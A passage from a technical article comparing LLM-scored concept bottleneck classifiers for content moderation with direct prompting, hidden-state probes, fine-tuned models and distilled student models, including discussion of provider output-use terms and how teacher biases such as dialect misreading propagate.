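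Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues also report that SCBM beats the best published result on four of the five datasets. Those published results were low enough that XLM-RoBERTa-large, the fine-tuned model that beats SCBM on three datasets, also beats them on the same four. On the fifth, the Reddit comments, SCBM does slightly better than XLM-RoBERTa-large, but an earlier system scored 0.610, higher than both.

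### What thousands of labels add

The large gap between SCBM and the directly prompted LLMs is harder to interpret because it combines the effect of asking about concepts with the effect of having labels. SCBM's classifier was trained on about 2,500 to 11,000 labelled texts, depending on the dataset, whereas Llama 3.1 was given none and GPT-4o at most five.

Labels matter so much here because they show how the annotators separated the categories. In the Reddit dataset, some of the comments labelled "neutral" contain toxic language. An LLM that relies on the everyday meaning of "neutral" will misclassify those comments, even if it interprets their content correctly. Without examples, both Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o did worse than random guessing on this dataset. Logistic regression on word features captures very little of a comment's meaning, but after training on 3,325 labelled comments it beat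 GPT-4o, even when GPT-4o was given five examples.

In the table's one comparison that holds the training labels constant, logistic regression averages 0.514 with word features and 0.670 with concept scores. Concept scores are therefore much better inputs than words. This doesn't show that they are better than the LLM's own opinion of the final label, because that opinion didn't have the benefit of the same labels.

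It would be easy to do so. If the teacher gives the label "offensive" a probability of s, a developer can fit

log-odds of the corrected probability = a + b × log(s / (1 − s))

which has only two numbers to learn. Suppose annotators flagged just half of the comments to which the teacher gives 0.9. With b = 1 and a = −2.2, the corrected probability is 0.5. A developer could also train a classifier on the LLM's hidden states, the long lists of numbers it computes internally before producing token probabilities, or fine-tune the LLM itself. Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues tried none of these, so their results can't show whether the concepts or the labels account for SCBM's lead over direct prompting. Other researchers have run each of these controls on other tasks.

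GPT-4o is also a different and probably much larger model than the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 that scored the concepts, though both date from 2024. Given five examples, GPT-4o had the best result of any method on GermEval and on classifying types of counter speech. The researchers suspect that GermEval was in its training data but could not check this.

### Refitting the LLM's own verdict

*LLM-Rubric* (2025) used the simplest of these controls. It describes a system that predicts, on a scale from 1 to 4, how satisfied a person will be with a conversation between a user and an IT-help assistant. GPT-3.5, now an old model, answered nine questions about each conversation. One was about overall satisfaction, and the other eight covered matters such as conciseness and whether the assistant cited sources. A small neural network then learned to predict individual human judges' ratings from GPT-3.5's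 answer probabilities.

For the control, the researchers trained the same network on the same human ratings but gave it only the probabilities for the overall question. These are the results on 741 ratings of simulated conversations:

| Prediction | Typical error | Correlation with the judge's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Always the average rating | 0.82 | None |
| GPT-3.5's overall rating, unadjusted | 0.856 | 0.182 |
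| GPT-3.5's overall rating, refitted | 0.801 | 0.198 |
| All nine questions | 0.396 | 0.401 |

Labels alone improved the LLM's overall verdict only a little, but the finer questions helped a great deal. This is the best evidence that asking about parts can elicit information that asking about the whole does not.

The size of the benefit is uncertain, though, because the two measures in the last row are inconsistent. If always predicting the average rating gives an error of 0.82, cutting the error to 0.396 means explaining about 77% of the variance, which requires a correlation of at least 0.88. The reported correlation of 0.401 corresponds to 16% of the variance. The researchers may have grouped the ratings differently for the two calculations.

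The network also had separate weights for each judge. Removing them reduced the correlation from 0.350 to 0.198 on 223 conversations with real users. The refitted overall rating reached a similar correlation, 0.211, with judge-specific weights, but the nine questions still had a smaller error without them. A moderation system normally predicts one agreed label instead of one person's opinion, so it may gain less from the extra questions.

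### Classifiers on hidden states

An LLM's hidden states often contain more information than its answers show. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) trained small linear classifiers, called probes, on the hidden states of Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. One probe predicted the correct answer and another predicted the answer the model would choose. The hidden states contained information about both, and the two probes often predicted different options.

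In *Structured but Silent* (2026), the task was to sort queries along three dimensions that describe which capabilities a query requires, and a prediction counted as correct only if all three were right. SCBM's teacher, Llama 3.1 8B, classified 68.0% of 920 test queries correctly when given four examples. A probe on the same model's hidden states reached 94.0%. But a trained classifier that saw only which words occurred in each query reached 83.3%, so training on labels alone can make a very crude model more accurate than a prompted LLM.

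On 220 queries with misleading surface cues, the probe classified 60.5% correctly, compared with 38.6% for the word-based classifier, so the probe's advantage came from something other than vocabulary.

These studies didn't include concept scores, but Benara and colleagues compared concept scores with hidden states for predicting brain activity. All their regressions learned from the same scans, so extra labels can't explain any difference in accuracy. Accuracy was the correlation between predicted and actual responses in scans from two stories that the regressions had not seen. Brain scans are noisy, which keeps these correlations low.

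Averaged over the three listeners, the question-based model reached 0.116. This was 26% better than Eng1000, the older interpretable model with 985 inputs, and 5% better than BERT, an early language model whose internal numbers people can't interpret. It was 7% worse than the best model built on LLaMA hidden states. The researchers chose that model from five layers in each of three LLaMA models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, while models with 7 and 8 billion parameters answered the questions. Some of the 7% may come from this larger choice of models rather than from using questions.

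A follow-up, *Evaluating scientific theories as predictive models in language neuroscience* (Singh, Antonello and colleagues, 2025), reversed the result. It started from 606 questions and kept 35 that proved consistently useful. Across eight listeners, five of whom had played no part in selecting the questions, the 35-question model did 12.0% better on average than models built on LLaMA hidden states. When trained on only five stories, about 75 minutes of listening, it beat the best alternative by 43.4%.

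Singh and colleagues attribute the model's larger advantage on small datasets to its short list of inputs. LLaMA's hidden states have thousands of dimensions, and a regression needs many examples to find reliable weights for all of them. A model with 35 questions has far fewer weights to learn. On recordings from electrodes in the brain, the model roughly matched GPT-2 XL's hidden states at many time points, but it also used measurements of the sound in that test, so the result isn't due to the questions alone.

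### Against a fine-tuned LLM

Ludan and colleagues tested their Text Bottleneck Model, which builds its concept list from the classifier's mistakes, on twelve datasets. GPT-4 proposed and scored the concepts. With few exceptions, each dataset had 250 training and 250 test texts. For comparison, they also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the training texts and prompted GPT-4 with up to ten labelled examples. These models are old now, but the comparison is still useful because the Text Bottleneck Model and the fine-tuned GPT-3.5 were trained on the same labels.

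| Datasets | Text Bottleneck Model | GPT-4 with up to ten examples | Fine-tuned GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three on sentiment (accuracy) | 0.896 | 0.840 | 0.900 |
| Six on other subjects (accuracy) | 0.745 | 0.765 | 0.823 |
| Three with numerical ratings (squared error, lower is better) | 0.671 | 0.783 | 0.593 |

On the nine datasets with accuracy scores, the bottleneck and GPT-4 with examples effectively tied, averaging 0.795 and 0.790. Fine-tuned GPT-3.5 did better, averaging 0.849. GPT-3.5 is a weaker model than GPT-4, which scored the concepts, so fine-tuning GPT-4 would probably have widened the gap.

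The bottleneck's largest advantage over GPT-4 in the sentiment group was on lines of poetry, where it scored 0.800 and GPT-4 scored 0.628. GPT-4 was given at most ten examples of how the annotators judged a poem's mood, while the bottleneck was given 250. Fine-tuned GPT-3.5 scored 0.820. Hate speech ratings followed the same pattern, with squared errors of 1.179 for the bottleneck, 1.666 for GPT-4 with examples and 1.079 for the fine-tuned model. On these tasks, most of the bottleneck's lead over prompting seems to come from having more labelled examples.

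With 250 test texts, chance can easily shift an accuracy by two or three percentage points, but two of the bottleneck's losses are far too large to be explained by chance. It scored 0.464 on sorting patents by subject, against 0.604 for fine-tuned GPT-3.5, and 0.755 on detecting fake news, against 0.950. The researchers suggest that some tasks don't divide into separate concepts whose effects can be added together. For example, whether a claim is true may depend on when somebody made it, so the claim and its date can't be scored independently. Sentiment is easier to divide, since a reviewer can like the food and dislike the service.

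GPT-4 also had trouble scoring some of the fake-news concepts, such as whether the facts in an article could be checked, which it had to judge without access to other sources. The fake-news result therefore reflects both a weak concept list and weak scores.

The bottleneck's good results should also be given slightly less weight, because some of its concepts amounted to asking GPT-4 for the final label. With those concepts, the system was partly refitting GPT-4's own label.

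### Results with newer models

Two studies from October 2026 use more recent LLMs, although both chose small ones. Butler and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 in their ten-question system. They compared the system with asking Haiku for the label directly and with logistic regression on word counts. The figures are percentages of correct predictions:

| Task | Haiku, asked directly | Regression on ten answers | Regression on words |
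|---|---|---|---|
| News topic, four labels | 89.7 | 81.3 | 80.0 |
| Emotion of online comments, seven labels | 38.7 | 41.0 | 31.3 |
| Credit risk, two labels | 50.7 | 69.0 | 62.3 |

Each regression learned from 400 labelled examples, while Haiku was given none when it predicted labels directly. This didn't matter on news, because Haiku and the annotators use labels like "Sports" and "Business" the same way, so reducing each article to ten answers only discarded information. On emotions, the researchers had merged 28 fine categories into seven, and a model can't infer the resulting boundaries from the names alone. The 2.3-point difference on emotions is too small to be sure of, since each test set had only 100 comments.

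On credit risk, Haiku labelled between 77% and 85% of applicants "at risk". It flagged 80% to 84% of the applicants who were at risk and 74% to 86% of those who weren't, so its yes-or-no answers carried almost no information. Refitting those answers using a few labels could not have helped much. Haiku's underlying probabilities might have been more informative, but the comparison used only its written answers.

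The ten questions helped, probably because some of them gave Haiku a task it could do. One question was whether an applicant had at least one account overdue by more than 60 days. But the credit data were originally a table of numbers, so a program could check this condition without an LLM. The main comparison omits the obvious baseline, a logistic regression on those numbers.

*Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin, 2026) studied persuasion on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and mark the replies that changed their mind. Given two replies to the same post, a classifier predicted which one had changed the poster's mind. LLMs compared pairs of exchanges to find 29 concepts, such as "concrete illustrations" and "confrontational tone", and GPT-5.4 mini scored each exchange from 0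 to 10 on every concept.

| Basis for the prediction | Number of inputs | Correct on 800 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Features designed by earlier researchers | 3,205 | 63.8% |
| Concept scores | 29 | 62.6% |
| The most reliable of those concepts | 16 | 62.1% |
| Text embeddings | 3,072 | 61.6% |
| Length of the reply | 1 | 59.3% |
| LLM asked which reply succeeded | None | 56.9% |

Text embeddings are vectors that a language model produces to represent a text's meaning, so they serve a similar purpose to hidden states here. A classifier using 29 readable scores did as well as one using the 3,072 unreadable numbers in an embedding when both were trained on the same labels. The margins of error are about three points either way, wider than the differences among the top four rows.

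When asked directly, the LLM did worse than a rule based on the length of the reply. This is weak evidence about how well it understood the arguments, because people on the forum tend to find longer replies convincing. A classifier can learn this from labels, but an LLM without labels has to predict what will persuade a stranger. More capable models may predict this better, but some conventions can be learned only from the data.

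Using more concepts did not always improve accuracy. Arnaudo and colleagues also gave a larger model, GPT-5.4, a sample of the exchanges and asked it to propose concepts directly. Its 42 concepts gave an accuracy of 59.9%, lower than the 61.3% from 16 concepts that the model proposed without seeing any exchanges.

### When a bottleneck costs accuracy

In principle, replacing a text with concept scores can never raise the best achievable accuracy. If x is the text, f(x) its concept scores and y the label, then

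average of max P(y | f(x)) ≤ average of max P(y | x)

where each maximum is over the possible labels. The left side is the accuracy of the best possible classifier on the scores, and the right side that of the best possible classifier on the full text. If two comments have identical scores but different labels, every classifier on those scores gets at least one of them wrong. With ten yes-or-no answers, there are only 1,024 different sets of scores, so such collisions are common.

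Real classifiers fall short of the best possible one because they learn from limited data. In ordinary linear regression with d inputs and n training examples, errors in the weights add roughly

σ² × d / n

to the squared error, where σ² is the variance of the noise in the labels. With 1,000 examples, this adds about 2% of σ² for 20 concepts and 20% for 200. Penalties on the weights reduce the problem without removing it. A short concept list therefore gives up some information in exchange for weights that are easier to learn. The exchange pays off most when labels are scarce, as in the brain scans with only five stories.

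To measure how the bottleneck itself affects accuracy, researchers need to compare results with and without it, using the same underlying model and labels. *Gated Concept Adapters* (Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor, 2026) reports this comparison. Unlike the other systems in this section, its system learns its own concepts during training, and LLMs name them afterwards. The results therefore show how passing a prediction through a concept layer affects accuracy, separately from any mistakes an LLM makes when it scores named concepts.

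| Task | Without concepts | With concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Emotions in online comments (macro-F1) | 0.523 | 0.459 |
| Toxic comments (F1) | 0.716 | 0.708 |
| News topics (accuracy) | 0.948 | 0.944 |

On emotions, most of the drop in score came from rare labels. A rare emotion has few examples from which the model can learn a separate concept, and macro-F1 gives it as much weight as a common one. A variant with a similar narrow layer but no training to make the concepts distinct scored 0.451, so that training doesn't seem to have caused the drop. The score rose to 0.509 when Ranjbar and colleagues fine-tuned the underlying model on the task and then froze it before adding the concepts.

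The news result helps explain why Butler and colleagues' system did so much worse than Haiku on the same dataset. A concept layer can keep almost all the information needed to classify news topics, so the loss must come mainly from the particular ten questions, their yes-or-no answers and the small training set. Ludan and colleagues' bottleneck, which could use up to 30 concepts, lost about five points on news.

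When the labels have obvious meanings, asking a good LLM directly is likely to be more accurate than using a concept classifier, and it needs no training data. When the labels follow local conventions, a concept classifier trained on a few hundred labelled examples can beat direct prompting, but a developer should also try using those examples to improve the LLM's own verdict. With thousands of examples, the concept classifier should be compared with an ordinary fine-tuned classifier. On GermEval, the plain logistic regression on Llama 3.1's concept scores had a macro-F1 only 0.009 lower than XLM-RoBERTa-large's, which is a small loss in exchange for weights that a moderator can read. On the seven types of counter speech, its macro-F1 was 0.144 lower.

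## Training a small model to produce the concept scores

A developer can avoid running the LLM on new texts by training a small model to imitate its concept scores. The LLM scores a collection of texts once, and the small model learns to predict all the scores from the text alone.

Such a student usually consists of an encoder, which turns a text into a vector h, and one output, or head, for each concept. The head for concept j computes

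sⱼ = sigmoid(wⱼ · h + bⱼ)

Each head is therefore a logistic regression on the same vector. The encoder reads the text once, however many concepts there are, and an extra concept costs only one more weighted sum. Training minimises

−Σᵢ Σⱼ [aᵢⱼ log sᵢⱼ + (1 − aᵢⱼ) log(1 − sᵢⱼ)]

where aᵢⱼ is the teacher's score for concept j on text i, and sᵢⱼ is the student's.

If the teacher gives the comment about the town 0.82 for "insulting", the loss is lowest when the student gives 0.82 too. This also works with a commercial teacher that returns only sampled answers. The student can't predict the random part of a "yes" or "no", so its expected loss is still lowest when it predicts the teacher's probability of "yes". A student trained on greedy answers also produces numbers between 0 and 1, but these measure how predictable the teacher's answer is, not how certain the teacher was.

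### Hundreds of answers in one pass

Benara and colleagues built a student for QA-Emb, their system of 674 yes-or-no questions for predicting brain activity. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, an encoder with about 125 million parameters, with one head per question. They trained it on Llama 3 8B's answers for 123,203 ten-word stretches of podcast stories and used another 30,801 stretches to decide when to stop training. On two stories the student had not seen, its answers agreed with Llama's 88.5% of the time.

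| Source of the answers | Average correlation with brain responses |
|---|---|
| LLM, asked every question | 0.114 |
| Student, probabilities | 0.113 |
| Student, rounded to yes or no | 0.111 |
| Older interpretable model (Eng1000) | 0.097 |

The student predicted brain activity almost as well as the LLM did, even though the two disagreed on about 78 of the 674 questions for a typical stretch of text. Benara and colleagues point out that each prediction draws on many questions and many stretches of text, so single errors matter little. They matter more in content moderation, because each verdict concerns one comment and may depend on a handful of concepts.

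The agreement rate can also overstate how well a student reproduces the teacher's judgements. If the teacher's output for a question is "no" on 95% of texts, a student that always outputs "no" matches it 95% of the time. Developers should therefore check agreement separately on the texts where the teacher's output was "yes".

*A General Framework for Producing Interpretable Semantic Text Embeddings* (2024) reports 96% agreement for a student model with a frozen encoder, in which only the heads are trained. Freezing the encoder makes it easy to add concepts, since a new head doesn't affect the existing scores. Fine-tuning the encoder lets it adapt to the concepts, but adding a concept later may change all the other scores.

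The same paper estimates what it would take to have the LLM itself answer 10,000 questions about each of 8.8 million articles. Even at 20 questions per call, this would require 4.4 billion calls and 1.5 trillion tokens. At the Decisions API's price of 10 cents per million tokens, that would cost about $150,000.

Grouping questions also makes the training labels cheaper. Oda and colleagues ask GPT-4o-mini a set of questions about a text at once and use its list of answers as labels. But if earlier answers influence later ones, the student learns that influence too.

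### CB-LLM and the true label

Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, avoid asking an LLM about the texts at all. Their text classifier, CB-LLM, which they presented at the ICLR conference in 2025, works in five steps:

1. ChatGPT lists concepts for each label separately. For Yelp reviews, it produced 248 concepts for the labels "positive" and "negative".
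2. A sentence-embedding model, which gives texts with similar meanings similar vectors, converts every text and every concept into a vector. The concept score is the dot product of the two.
3. A correction sets a score to zero if it is negative, or if ChatGPT listed the concept for a label other than the text's true one.
4. An encoder with one output per concept learns to match the corrected scores.
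5. A sparse linear classifier learns to predict the label from these outputs, with negative values set to zero.

Scoring by similarity took 1.7 hours for the 560,000 training texts and 476 concepts of DBpedia, a set of encyclopedia entries. Llama 3 8B needed 8.8 hours for 1,000 of those texts, and at that rate the full set would take about 200 days. But similarity is a cruder measure than an answer to a question. For example, "The food was not overpriced" may score high for "overpriced" because it concerns the same subject.

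These are the accuracies with RoBERTa as the encoder:

| Dataset | Similarity scores, uncorrected | Similarity scores, corrected | Llama's labels for 1,000 texts | Ordinary fine-tuned RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.901 | 0.941 | 0.927 | 0.946 |
| Yelp reviews | 0.931 | 0.981 | 0.953 | 0.978 |
| News topics | 0.901 | 0.945 | 0.897 | 0.951 |
| DBpedia | 0.983 | 0.993 | 0.984 | 0.992 |

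Before the correction, similarity scores for the whole training set did worse than Llama's labels for 1,000 texts on three of the four datasets. They did better on all four with GPT-2 as the encoder, so it is unclear which kind of label is better. The correction adds 3.6 percentage points on average, which brings CB-LLM level with an ordinary classifier.

The correction also changes what the scores mean. Suppose ChatGPT listed "overpriced" for negative reviews, and a customer complains about the prices but loves the restaurant. Because the review's label is "positive", the correction sets "overpriced" to zero. The average target for a review with a given text is

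max(similarity, 0) × P(true label = the concept's label | text)

If two reviews both have a similarity of 0.5 to "overpriced", but one has a 90% chance of being negative and the other a 10% chance, their average targets are 0.45 and 0.05. The second customer may have complained just as much about the prices, but anyone who reads the score will think the review hardly mentions them.

New texts have no true label, so the student has to estimate the label in order to estimate each concept. The final classifier then predicts the label from scores that already contain an estimate of it. This should raise accuracy whether or not the concept scores become more correct. The correction does little harm when a concept belongs to only one label, as "sports events" does among news topics. It can't restore a concept that the similarity score missed, and it doesn't remove false matches that fall under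 the right label.

Sun and colleagues asked people to rate, from 1 to 5, how well a concept fit the texts that scored highest for it. CB-LLM averaged 4.12, compared with 2.75 for the version with Llama's labels. However, the top texts for "overpriced" will nearly all be negative reviews, so this test covers few of the positive reviews whose scores the correction removes.

In another test, the researchers deleted "overpriced" from the Yelp classifier, and 2,726 predictions changed from negative to positive. A separate language model classified 79% of those reviews as clearly implying high prices. The other 21% may have changed because the "overpriced" score partly measured general dissatisfaction, although the separate model may also have missed some complaints about price.

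A student can pick up label information even without such a correction. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* found strong leakage in the label-free image model whose similarity measure CB-LLM uses to compare outputs with targets. Leakage is easy to overlook because, as *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) notes, it doesn't directly reduce a model's performance.

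### A graph of concepts

The students described so far predict every concept separately from the encoder's vector. In *Distilling LLM Reasoning into a Graph of Concept Predictors*, Yu and Zhao (2026) let some concepts depend on others. In their example, the student scores the food and the service in a restaurant review, combines the two into an overall impression, and predicts the label from that.

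The teacher, Llama 3 70B, proposes the graph by listing yes-or-no concepts that a careful annotator would check and naming the earlier concepts each one depends on. A program removes near-duplicates and concepts with "near-random" answers, then keeps a link only if the teacher's answers on a sample of texts support it. This removed 28% to 40% of the proposed links. The final graphs had 5 to 8 concepts for topics and sentiment, and 14 to 19 for harder tasks.

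The test for random answers is questionable because it removes any concept whose answers are almost evenly split, with a "yes" share between about 37% and 63%. If half the comments in a dataset are insulting, the test removes "insulting" even if the teacher labels every comment correctly.

Each concept has its own small neural network, which takes as input the encoder's vector and the student's predictions for the other concepts that concept depends on. The label is predicted by a network of the same kind, which also receives the encoder's vector, so the label can depend on information that no concept captures. The design is therefore not a strict bottleneck, and a moderator can't work out a verdict from the concept scores alone.

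Training proceeds in rounds. In each round, the program looks for texts worth sending to the teacher, using three criteria:

- the student is uncertain about them
- they would change the student in different ways
- together they cover the range of remaining texts

It prioritises texts that meet all three criteria, each of which gives more weight to concepts with more links. In the restaurant example, the food, the service and the label have one link each and the overall impression has three, so uncertainty about the overall impression counts three times as much as uncertainty about the food.

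The program then retrains only the networks that cause most of the error in the final label. To find them, it compares two losses for each concept i:

Δᵢ = average of [loss with i's inputs corrected − loss with i's inputs and i itself corrected]

The "inputs" of i are the concepts it depends on, and correcting a concept means replacing the student's answer with the teacher's. Suppose the student misses a complaint about slow service, and the loss is 0.60. Correcting "service" lowers the loss to 0.25, so Δ for "service" is 0.35. With the food and service correct, also correcting "overall impression" lowers the loss only to 0.22, so its Δ is 0.03. The overall impression was wrong mainly because of the mistake about service, so the program retrains the service network. The teacher also writes 200 short practice texts for each selected concept.

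Yu and Zhao tested the method on eight datasets. They first compared it with eight ways of choosing texts for a student that learns only final labels. Every method could use the same number of teacher tokens, 20% of what it would take to label the full training set, so the label-only students saw more texts. The graph method was still the most accurate on all eight datasets, beating the best rival by 0.8 to 2.4 percentage points.

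They then compared designs at a 50% budget. The figures are percentages of correct predictions:

| Task | No concepts | Flat concepts | Graph without targeted retraining | Full graph method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 63.2 | 65.7 | 64.9 | 68.4 |
| Emotions in comments | 30.0 | 30.8 | 30.0 | 31.9 |
| Stance of tweets | 41.8 | 44.3 | 43.2 | 47.8 |
| Death in hospital | 84.0 | 86.1 | 85.0 | 89.3 |
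| News topics | 86.7 | 87.2 | 86.7 | 88.0 |
| Amazon reviews | 92.1 | 92.7 | 92.2 | 93.4 |
| Film reviews | 88.9 | 89.9 | 89.1 | 91.2 |
| Yelp reviews | 94.0 | 94.7 | 94.1 | 95.6 |

The full method beats the flat design by 1.8 points on average, and by 2.6 points on the first four tasks, which have larger graphs. Some of the gaps are small enough for chance to matter, but all eight point the same way. Without targeted retraining, the graph falls below the flat design on every task, so a developer who copies only the graph shouldn't count on a gain. (Another chart in the paper gives 44.6 instead of 43.2 for stance without retraining, which would put it slightly ahead of the flat design on that task.)

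Yu and Zhao also prove that, if the graph is right, the lowest loss a flat design can reach is higher than the graph's by

E[TC(concepts | text)]

where TC, the total correlation, measures how much the concepts still depend on one another once the text is known. As they acknowledge, this loss covers the concepts and the label together, so the result doesn't guarantee more accurate labels. And if the teacher always gives the same answers to the same text, the text determines every answer and TC is zero. The graph can still help in practice, because the encoder's vector leaves out part of the text and one concept's answer may fill a gap for another.

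The links also let mistakes spread. During training, each network receives the teacher's answers for the concepts it depends on, but in use it receives the student's answers, which include kinds of errors absent from its training data.

These students learned from the teacher's labels, but the researchers tested them against the datasets' human labels. That may partly explain why the graph method reached 88.0% on news topics while CB-LLM, which had human labels for the whole training set and also fine-tuned its encoder, reached 94.5%.

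### What the student saves

Yu and Zhao estimate that using the student reduces computation by a factor of 100,000 to a million. Their figures imply that the student uses about 100 million operations per text. A transformer needs roughly two operations per parameter for each token, so 100 million operations would be enough to run a model with only 500,000 parameters on a 100-token text. The estimate probably leaves out the encoder.

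A rough calculation that includes it still shows a large saving. The table assumes a 100-token comment, 200 concepts and 15 tokens per question, as in the earlier discussion of caching.

| Concept scorer | Tokens per comment | Operations per comment |
|---|---|---|
| 8-billion-parameter LLM, no caching | 23,000 | 370 trillion |
| The same LLM with the comment cached | 3,100 | 50 trillion |
| 125-million-parameter encoder | 100 | 0.025 trillion |

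The student needs about 2,000 times less computation than the LLM does with caching. Whether that saving justifies building a student depends on how many comments need scoring. At the Decisions API's price, the LLM's scores for one comment cost about $0.0003. A forum with 10,000 comments a day would pay $3 a day, hardly enough to justify an engineer's time, while a platform with 10 million would pay $3,100.

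Speed may matter more than price, because a student model is fast enough to check a comment before it appears. The student can also run on a company's own machines, so private texts stay there.

The student's scores are also easier to reproduce. The student computes them without sampling, no provider can withdraw it, and it is small enough to run in 32-bit arithmetic, which makes rounding differences negligible. However, two students of the same teacher can end up with different scores if their training starts from different random weights. A developer who wants repeatable verdicts therefore has to keep the trained student, not just the training procedure.

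### A second layer of error

The student's error on a concept is the sum of two parts:

student − truth = (student − teacher) + (teacher − truth)

Suppose the teacher is right about "insulting" for 85% of comments and the student agrees with it on 88.5%. If their errors are unrelated, the student is right on about 77% of comments (0.85 × 0.885 + 0.15 × 0.115). Its accuracy could be higher than the teacher's if it smooths out the teacher's random mistakes, or as low as 73.5% if it disagrees only where the teacher was right. The developer needs some human labels for the concepts because agreement with the teacher isn't enough to determine the student's accuracy.

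The downstream classifier should learn from the student's scores, since it will receive those in use, and it is best fitted on texts that the student didn't see in training. A student often imitates its teacher more closely on its training texts than on new ones, so a classifier fitted on the training texts would give the scores too much weight.

Unfamiliar texts are a bigger worry. An LLM has read a vast range of writing and may recognise an insult in new slang or another dialect. A small student learned "insulting" from a few thousand or a few hundred thousand examples, and may rely on words that happened to accompany insults in them. QA-Emb, CB-LLM and the graph method were all tested on texts from the same sources as their training texts, so their results don't show how quickly scores get worse on texts from other sources. Yu and Zhao mention that a changing stream of texts may require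 a new graph, because a fixed one won't include a concept that becomes important later.

A developer can watch for this by sending a random sample of new comments to the teacher and tracking how often the student agrees. At the price above, 1,000 comments cost about 31 cents. The sample has to be random because the student can be confidently wrong about unfamiliar material, and checking only its uncertain cases would miss those errors. The developer can then add the comments on which the two models disagree to the next round of training.

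### What providers allow

Commercial providers restrict the use of their models' output for training. OpenAI's business agreement of May 2025 forbids customers from developing AI models that compete with its products and services. It makes an exception for models "primarily intended to categorize, classify, or organize data", provided the customer doesn't distribute them or offer them commercially to others. A company could therefore train a concept scorer for its own moderators. Selling the scorer or publishing its weights would fall outside the exception, and OpenAI might well see it as competition, since the Decisions API offers a similar service. ConductAtlas, an archive of companies' terms, lists a newer version from January 2026, so developers would need to check that the exception still applies.

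Anthropic's commercial terms, as ConductAtlas quotes them, forbid customers from using its services to build a competing product or train competing AI models without its approval. Its terms for schools contain the same clause. Anthropic's help page *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?* is worded more strictly. It rules out training or developing AI models without written permission, then explains which uses Anthropic permits. A developer who wants to use Claude as a teacher should check whether those uses include training a concept scorer, or ask for permission.

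Keeping the LLM in the system doesn't entirely avoid the issue, because even a logistic regression fitted to live concept scores is a model developed from the provider's output. Developers can avoid a provider's service terms by running an open-weight teacher on their own machines, but some open-weight licences also restrict what people may train on the output.

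## What happens when the language model judges wrongly

A student trained to imitate the teacher's scores also learns some of the teacher's mistakes. Mistakes that follow no pattern do limited harm. If the teacher scores one harmless remark too high for "insulting" and a similar one too low, the student can't predict either error from the text, so it learns something close to the average of the two scores. But the student can learn mistakes that depend on the text. If the teacher consistently misreads irony, the student learns to misread it too, and training on more comments scored by the same teacher won't correct this. Reading the teacher's probabilities instead of sampling its answers won't correct it either, because that only makes the wrong score repeatable.

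*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) makes the same distinction for regressions that use an LLM's labels. Small errors that are unrelated to other variables mainly shrink the weights, which standard methods can correct. Large errors that correlate with other variables bias the estimates, and collecting more data doesn't remove the bias.

### A teacher that overrates one dialect

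The following example is invented. Suppose people on a forum write in two dialects, A and B. The teacher scores "aggressive" correctly in dialect A but gives 0.3 too much in dialect B, perhaps because some everyday expressions in B sound like threats. Suppose also that the right rule for "offensive" is

total = 4 × true aggressiveness − 2

A mild comment with a true score of 0.3 should then get a total of −0.8 and a probability of 0.31, and it does in dialect A. In dialect B the teacher gives it 0.6, which raises the total to 0.4 and the probability to 0.60, so a classifier that uses this rule flags it.

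Training can remove the error if the annotators judged both dialects fairly and another concept reveals the dialect. If "colloquial" scores 1 for every comment in B and 0 for every comment in A, the classifier can learn

total = 4 × aggressive − 1.2 × colloquial − 2

which subtracts exactly what the teacher added.

Without such a concept, fair labels help less, because the classifier can't distinguish a mild comment in dialect B from a comment in dialect A that was correctly scored 0.6. If 90% of the comments with that score are in dialect A, their average probability of being offensive is 0.57, and the classifier flags them all. If half are in dialect B, the average is 0.45, so the classifier flags none of them and misses the aggressive comments in dialect A.

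Labels don't help if the annotators misread dialect B in the same way as the teacher, or if the developer used the teacher's own labels. The test labels then contain the same error, so the measured accuracy looks fine. Even with fair test labels, overall accuracy can fall too little to reveal the problem. If 10% of comments are in dialect B and the classifier wrongly flags a fifth of those, accuracy falls by only two percentage points. A developer has to measure errors separately for each dialect, using labels from people who know it.

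### How often teachers agree with people

The most direct evidence on concept scores comes from an old study by Ludan and colleagues, who asked crowd workers the same concept questions that GPT-4 had answered for two of their datasets. The table shows results for the median concept and the average over concepts.

| Measure of agreement | Restaurant reviews | Fake news |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer, median | 0.893 | 0.549 |
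| Same answer, average | 0.824 | 0.571 |
| Correlation, median | 0.814 | 0.317 |
| Correlation, average | 0.759 | 0.305 |

On restaurant reviews, the averages are lower than the medians, so agreement must have been much lower for a few concepts than for the rest. Agreement was lower on fake news mostly because of the hard-to-score concepts mentioned earlier. When the crowd workers had no clear majority, the researchers recorded "uncertain", so part of the disagreement may reflect the workers' own confusion.

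Benara and colleagues tested several LLMs on 54 sets of texts with yes-or-no labels. The models did fairly well on average, but they barely beat chance on the question "Is the input about math research?" The texts for which the correct answer was "no" came from other quantitative fields, such as chemistry, and were full of numbers and notation, so the models said "yes" to most of them. A developer could easily miss this systematic error. The same question would probably have worked well on a mixture of poems, recipes and mathematics papers.

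Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues also collected mixed ratings for SCBM's adjectives. Across all four types of counter speech in the survey, the 15 raters called 42% of the adjectives relevant, 30% possibly relevant and 28% irrelevant. An irrelevant adjective could result from an error by the teacher or by the gate that reweights the teacher's scores. The survey also couldn't show which adjectives the teacher had wrongly scored low.

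More recent studies cover ordinary labels rather than concepts. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested 18 LLMs on 37 annotation tasks from the social sciences, from spotting humour to sorting political manifestos by subject. The models included GPT-4o and SCBM's teacher, Llama 3.1 8B. The average F1 ranged from about 0.2 on the hardest tasks to above 0.8 on the easiest, even though the researchers had removed texts on which annotators disagreed.

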